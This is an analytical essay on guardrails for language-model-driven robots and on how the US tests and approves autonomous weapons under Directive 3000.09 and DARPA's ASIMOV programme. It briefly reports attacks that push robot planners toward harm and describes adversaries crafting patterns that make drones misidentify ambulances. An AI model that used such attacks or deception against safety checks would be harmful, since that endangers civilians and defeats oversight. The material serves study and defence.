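Many newer robots use a large language model as their planner. The user types a request, and the model writes a sequence of commands such as "go to region 2". Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a guardrail called RoboGuard for these robots. A designer gives it general rules in English, such as "do not harm humans", and it works in two stages:

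1. A second language model reads the rules and the robot's current map of places and objects. It never sees the user's request, so a user cannot talk it out of the rules. It writes a formula in temporal logic for each rule. If the map shows somebody asleep in region 2, one formula might be □¬goto(region 2), meaning "never go to region 2".
2. A conventional program checks the plan against all the formulas together. A plan that satisfies them goes ahead. For any other plan, the program substitutes behaviour that does satisfy them.

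In tests with requests designed to make the robot do harm, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%, without reducing performance on safe plans. The researchers used simulations and a wheeled robot in and around an office building. They also proved that the second stage always produces a plan that satisfies the formulas, but they note that this makes the robot safe only if the formulas match what the designer meant by safety.

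*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that RoboGuard checks plans before the robot starts and does not supervise it continuously. If somebody lies down in region 3 after the check, the old formulas still govern the plan. But guardrails that check each action as it comes tend to miss dangers that build up over time, according to *RoboSafe* (2025), such as a stove left on, where no single action is harmful. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of Arkin's governor and its successors, and proposes keeping a running total of small deviations.

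### From sensors and sentences to facts

All these systems reason from facts that another component must supply, and most of the tests bypass that component. The game gives the normative supervisor exact positions. The care robot's test program simulated what its sensors would report. The arm's governor takes only text as input, so "move the box to the left shelf" gets the same score whether or not a child is standing there.

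The supervisor can fail even with perfect data. Pac-Man sometimes ate a ghost that was not scared when the supervisor checked it, because both reached a power pellet on the same turn and the ghost became scared too late for the rule to apply. The definition of "in range" also differs between the two papers on the supervisor. The first includes ghosts "one or fewer" cells from Pac-Man's next square, while the second gives the distance as "1". Read literally, the second definition would miss a ghost in the square Pac-Man is about to enter. This is presumably a slip in the text, but a theorem prover would not catch it, because its proofs start from such definitions.

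Everyday words such as "undressed" are harder still. Assadi and Inverardi consider the rule that a care robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. They give each garment a value and count the user as dressed when the total reaches 0.8. Trousers are worth 0.5 and a shirt 0.4, so together they are enough. But a sock is worth 0.12, a hat 0.11 and a tie 0.1, so a man wearing these and trousers but no shirt scores 0.83, and the robot would open the curtains. The method at least expresses the judgement in numbers that the user can see and change.

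Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, are among the few to have measured how well software can translate written rules. They collected 203 safety rules for chemistry laboratory robots from manuals and similar sources, and expanded them to 812 examples by paraphrasing. For each rule, a language model has to fill in fields for the hazard type, the substances, the robot actions covered, the condition to check, the severity, and the response to a violation. For a warning against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, the condition is that the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance.

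On rules from sources that the model had not seen in training, the best version reproduced the condition exactly in only 23.1% of cases. It was much better at identifying which actions a rule covers, scoring 79.4 out of 100. When the researchers compiled the translated rules into run-time checks for a simulated robot, unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of runs, compared with 39.5% when an untrained version of the model did the translating. An inexact translation can still be safe if it means the same thing, so 23.1% somewhat understates the quality. But with that many unsafe events, the guard falls far short of the near-perfect compliance that rule engines achieve when people supply the facts.

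LabGuard rejects a translated rule that has a missing field or names a substance not in its registry. A complete rule that names the wrong acid still passes if that acid is in the registry, and the robot then enforces it as reliably as a correct rule.

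## Testing and approving autonomous weapons in the United States

The LabGuard team at least measured how often its guard failed. An army that wants to deploy an autonomous weapon needs similar measurements and has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is funding work on how to measure a weapon's ethical performance. A Pentagon directive sets out the testing and approval an autonomous weapon needs before troops may use it.

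### Measuring the task and the machine separately

DARPA's programme is called ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The contractors are developing benchmarks, along with simulators that generate many versions of a military scenario at increasing levels of ethical difficulty. They are not building weapons or the software that controls them. DARPA intends to let anyone test and use the tools.

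According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the benchmarks should measure how ethically difficult a use case is and, separately, how ready a system is to perform in it. Suppose two manufacturers each run 1,000 tests and their systems pass the same number. If one manufacturer used ethically easier cases, the equal scores would not show that the systems are equally ready.

| | Easy scenarios passed | Hard scenarios passed | All scenarios passed |
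|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 891 of 900 (99%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 95.1% |
| Drone B | 100 of 100 (100%) | 720 of 900 (80%) | 82.0% |

Drone B does better in both kinds of scenario, but its overall score is lower because its manufacturer ran mostly hard tests. A buyer who saw only the last column would choose the worse drone.

Difficulty is also hard to measure, partly because the tasks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for machines. A soldier can usually recognise a frightened man trying to surrender. A drone may not, though it may be better at tracking 40 vehicles at once. If experts rate scenarios by how hard they would be for a person, the ratings may be a poor guide to where a drone will fail.

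DARPA also counts adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the programme. That makes sense for a military tool, but obedience and ethics can conflict. If a drone does not carry out a lawful but needlessly destructive attack, it follows its commander less closely but harms fewer people. A single score combining obedience and ethics would hide this conflict.

The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, has been frank about the odds: "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

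### An argument stored as a graph

Arkin has worked on this problem with Alan Wagner of Penn State and with Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman of Lockheed Martin. Their proposed method starts from an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The main claim is that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can test that directly, so they split it into five claims, one for each of the Pentagon's principles for AI. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines them roughly as follows.

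| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgement and remain responsible for the system |
| Equitable | The department takes steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the system and can audit it |
| Reliable | The system has well-defined uses, and engineers test it for them |
| Governable | People can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways |

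The researchers keep splitting each claim until it is small enough to check against something a tester can observe. They store the result as a graph, in which links connect each claim to the claims and evidence that support it. For example, the claim that a drone will not damage hospitals might rest on three others:

- The software blocks every attack whose predicted blast reaches a marked hospital. Engineers could check this exhaustively.
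- The map marks every hospital in the area. Somebody could compare it with a survey on the ground.
- The software does not underestimate the blast. Engineers could compare its predictions with live explosions.

Logic can establish only the first of these claims. If the three claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 86%. A large graph with many such branches could therefore provide quite weak support for its main claim, even if every piece of evidence in it looks strong.

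If the argument is stored as a graph, a program can follow the links after a change, such as a new blast model, and list every claim that needs new evidence. But it cannot list a claim that nobody thought to include, such as that no patients have moved into the school next door, or check whether a claim states the law correctly. If the graph used the group's loose definition of proportionality, testers could collect strong evidence that the weapon meets that definition without showing that it complies with the law.

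### A number for the law and letters for ethics

Arkin and colleagues want to turn the graph into "readiness levels" that testers, commanders and operators can use. A weapon would get a number for legal compliance under each of the five principles, and might also get letters for ethical abilities that go beyond the law.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The proposed use is illegal |
| 1 | The weapon meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it |
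| 2 or more | The weapon exceeds the minimum by an increasing percentage |
| A | It deliberately reduces harm to civilians beyond what the law requires |
| B | It supports honourable conduct |
| C | "Jus ad bellum assurance" |
| D | It helps troops reason about difficult choices |

The letters cover attacks that are lawful but may still be wrong. For example, a soldier may legally shoot at a child soldier who is attacking him, but there may be another way to stop the child. It may also be lawful to destroy infrastructure that both an army and civilians use, but this may leave the civilians with serious problems after the war.

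The letter C is probably a mistake. *Jus ad bellum* concerns whether it is just to go to war, which a drone cannot assure. The paper's discussion of civilians after a war concerns *jus post bellum*, so C should presumably refer to that.

Keeping the letters separate from the numbers is a good idea, because it stops a weapon from making up for illegality with honour. The numbers above 1 are harder to interpret, because the law has no unit of compliance. It isn't clear what it would mean for an attack to be 20% more lawful than the minimum. Testers could count civilian casualties instead, but the lawful number depends on the military advantage of each attack. The paper also doesn't specify how large an improvement is needed for a 2.

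### Thousands of versions of one convoy

To calculate a readiness level, the researchers combine three assessments:

1. **Ethical difficulty** describes the use case. They score it before any simulation.
2. **Ethical capability** describes the weapon on paper. They score it in advance too, from documents such as its design and test records.
3. **Ethical activity** describes what the weapon does in simulation, so it can differ from run to run.

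The paper does not give the formula that combines them. Its example is a scene that Arkin's group had used to demonstrate the governor, with a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The simulator generates many variants of this scene. It could, for instance, change the taxi's position, the number of people inside, the visibility and whether the hospital appears on the map. Six such features with five settings each would give 5⁶ = 15,625 variants.

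This would be a much better test than the original demonstration because it could expose flaws such as the governor choosing the bomb without evaluating the missile. It would also show why the second and third assessments can differ. A reviewer who read only the governor's design documents might give it an A, but the weapon should lose the A once simulations revealed the flaw.

The researchers also want to record what the weapon senses, how it interprets the context and how it decides whether to attack. Without these records, testers can judge only the outcome. If a drone holds fire because it failed to detect the convoy, the people in the taxi survive and the testers will count the run as a success.

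The paper outlines this method but reports no test results.

### What 3,000 trials without a violation show

Suppose a weapon passes 3,000 trials without breaking a rule. If its true rate of violations is p, and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For n trials without a violation,

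p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A true rate of 0.1% would mean about ten violations in 10,000 attacks. Whether that is acceptable is a moral and legal question, but testers can at least state it clearly. Tightening the bound requires many trials. At one field trial a day, 3,000 would take more than eight years, so most will have to be simulations.

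Simulated trials are often not independent. Suppose the simulator runs 100 trials on each of 30 maps, and the weapon's mistakes depend entirely on the map. The 3,000 trials then count as only 30, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Generating 15,625 variants of one convoy scene has the same weakness, because the variants may all share one street plan and one model of a taxi.

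The overall rate can also hide a serious problem with rare events. If an ambulance appears in one trial out of 200, 3,000 trials include only about 15 ambulances. Even if the weapon spares all 15, it could still have a failure rate of up to 18%, attacking nearly one ambulance in five. Testers can easily add more ambulances with a scenario generator. But to convert the results into an overall rate, they need to know how often ambulances will appear in the war, much as a classifier's reliability depends on the share of combatants in the town.

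Finally, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If a simulator gives the weapon clean images, it tests how the weapon makes decisions but provides little evidence of how its camera performs in smoke or heavy rain. Testers can partly remedy this by repeating a sample of the simulated scenarios on a test range and checking whether the weapon makes the same mistakes in both. If it doesn't, the other simulated results deserve much less trust.

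### Enemies who look for the failures

These calculations assume that situations arise by chance, but an enemy can choose them. Suppose one pattern of reflective tape in 10,000 makes a drone mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher. If each trial uses a random pattern, 3,000 trials have only about a 26% chance of finding the problem. An enemy who captures a drone can keep testing patterns until one works, then put it on every ambulance in a town. The drone would then misidentify close to 100% of the ambulances there, compared with 0.01% if the patterns were random.

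Testers can respond by hiring people to attack the system as an enemy would. This finds many failures that random trials miss, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate as random trials can. If the hired team fails to fool the weapon, a different team, or the same team with more time, might still succeed.

Software updates cause a different problem, because the earlier trials tested an older version of the weapon. Keeping the rules separate from the learned components helps. If a lawyer amends one of the governor's formulas, a computer can recheck every combination of its true-or-false inputs. But if engineers retrain the perception software, it may mislabel images it used to label correctly, and only new trials can show this. A proof about the weapon's decisions still applies after an update only if the new software meets the proof's assumptions.

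The number of trials soon becomes unmanageable. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drones, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Running 3,000 trials on one software version of each would take 1.2 million trials, and an army at war may want new versions every few weeks. If the drones are cheap, though, testers can afford to crash some of them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

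The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version doesn't either. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate".

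Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

| Stage | What the directive requires |
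|---|---|
| Before formal development | A design that allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, a plan for testing, and a preliminary legal review |
| Before fielding | Tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action; training for operators; proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly; and a full legal review |
| After a change | New tests to check that safety features still work, and another senior review if the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially |

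The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before it continues.

The directive's text addresses many of the weaknesses of testing. It requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", an analysis of unexpected behaviour, and monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings. It also requires further tests when an update creates a new operating state, and a change to the table of transitions between states may require retesting the whole system. Editing a single entry in the Navy's mission orders could arguably count as such a change.

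The directive doesn't say how much testing is enough. It requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" and makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A weapon with 3,000 successful trials might therefore pass or fail, depending on what officials consider sufficient. This flexibility is defensible, since a drone that hunts for people in a city should need stronger evidence than one that attacks ships in the open ocean. But outsiders cannot tell how strict a standard the officials are applying.

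The directive also differs from the ethical governor in its main aim, which is to prevent "unintended engagements". In these, a weapon uses force against something its commander or operator did not mean to target, or causes more collateral damage than the law and the orders allow. The governor checks whether an action is lawful, whatever the commander intended. Under the directive, if a commander deliberately sends a weapon to attack a school and it hits the school, the weapon has worked as intended, and the safeguard is the commander's own duty to obey the law.

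Under the directive, the goal is an acceptable level of risk that still allows the mission to succeed, not the lowest possible risk. The directive explicitly rejects making a weapon safe by never letting it attack. A governor that holds fire in every uncertain case could therefore do well on safety but make the weapon ineffective.

### Exemptions and waivers

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. This is reasonable because using these systems rarely raises hard questions about whether a target is military or civilian.

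The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is broader. These weapons may engage only targets that an operator has selected, but their software may find and rank the targets, present them to the operator and time the shot. An operator who accepts a recommendation has formally selected the target, even with only ten seconds to decide. The weapon still needs testing and a legal review, but the three senior officials don't have to examine it.

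*Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover software that directs many weapons at once, as well as the drones and missiles. The directive already defines an autonomous weapon by what a system can do, but people tend to apply that definition to the drone or missile. If software in a command centre will soon choose targets, it makes sense to test that software as a weapon too.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, the 2012 version contained the same provision. The waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing, so a rushed weapon should still go through realistic tests. Congress has taken an interest in these waivers. The section title in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* is "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive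 3000.09".

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the department was serious about having a policy, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of these weapons.

### Who checks that the reviews happen?

The Pentagon reveals little about its senior reviews, so it is hard to judge how well they work. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that, before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the complete process. After the revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department was still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions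 Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed test report could show an enemy how to fool a weapon. But the department could publish how many weapons it has approved, rejected and exempted without revealing much.

Strict rules protect people only if someone has time to enforce them, and there are signs that the people who do the checking are stretched. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which covers findings by the Government Accountability Office, a watchdog that works for Congress, reports that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that officials told the watchdog that AI projects,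 including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's guidelines. Neither finding shows that an unsafe weapon has reached the troops.

### The order to rewrite the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026), President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum directs the military to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. The Pentagon can meet both aims if the new methods make testing faster, but not by testing less.

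Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He questions whether 90 days is enough time to analyse the risks and warns that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He adds that the United States could lose access to bases in an allied country after an incident there, which gives its enemies a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. His six questions include whether allies have been told about autonomous weapons on their territory and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

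A short deadline does not by itself make a policy worse, and the Pentagon could have used the revision to set clearer standards. Gallego's point about allied bases is the most persuasive because it gives even a commander who cares only about winning a reason to test for deception.

By contrast, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill that month would write the existing review process into law, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. The Pentagon could then no longer drop the process by editing its own directive. The bill would also require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and would create a database of failures and near misses. Near misses usually happen more often than violations, so they can reveal a problem sooner. However, the Pentagon's budget request proposed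 a two-thirds cut to the office that would have to ensure the weapons work in realistic conditions.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. Nobody appears to have reported a new text by early December, so the 2023 directive is probably still in force.

The Pentagon is reorganising to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo calls for nominating its commander by 7 January 2027 and reaching an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise the command. The command's approved mission stresses building unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, which will put pressure on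 any test programme that takes years.

### The talks in Geneva

In November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, Jurist reported. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents. The parties instead asked a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement.

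### Does any rule require an ethical governor?

Directive 3000.09 does not require an ethical governor. It requires certain results and lets engineers choose how to achieve them. A manufacturer could seek approval for a weapon with a fully learned controller, provided that its tests, operator controls and legal reviews satisfied the officials. The 2026 memorandum does not require a governor either, and the Geneva experts have not yet drafted their instrument.

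Explicit rules would make some of the directive's requirements easier to meet. A weapon that must stop when it leaves its permitted area has to compare its position with a boundary, as one simple constraint in Arkin's governor does. The directive also requires technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, and a written formula is easier to audit than a neural network. But a weapon could satisfy the rule on boundaries without representing hospitals, surrender or proportionality.

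There is no well-known example of a fielded weapon with an ethical governor. Arkin's prototype ran in simulation, and the Navy's submarines went to sea without ethical constraints in their mission software. The lack of a well-known example is only weak evidence that no such weapon exists, because the Pentagon does not discuss individual reviews and a manufacturer might use a similar filter under another name.

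Experts don't agree on how many fully autonomous weapons are in use. *Defining Autonomy* states that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, though Russia's V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. If a drone relies on an operator to choose its target, the operator makes some of the decisions that an ethical governor would otherwise make, until jamming cuts the radio link and the drone has to continue alone.
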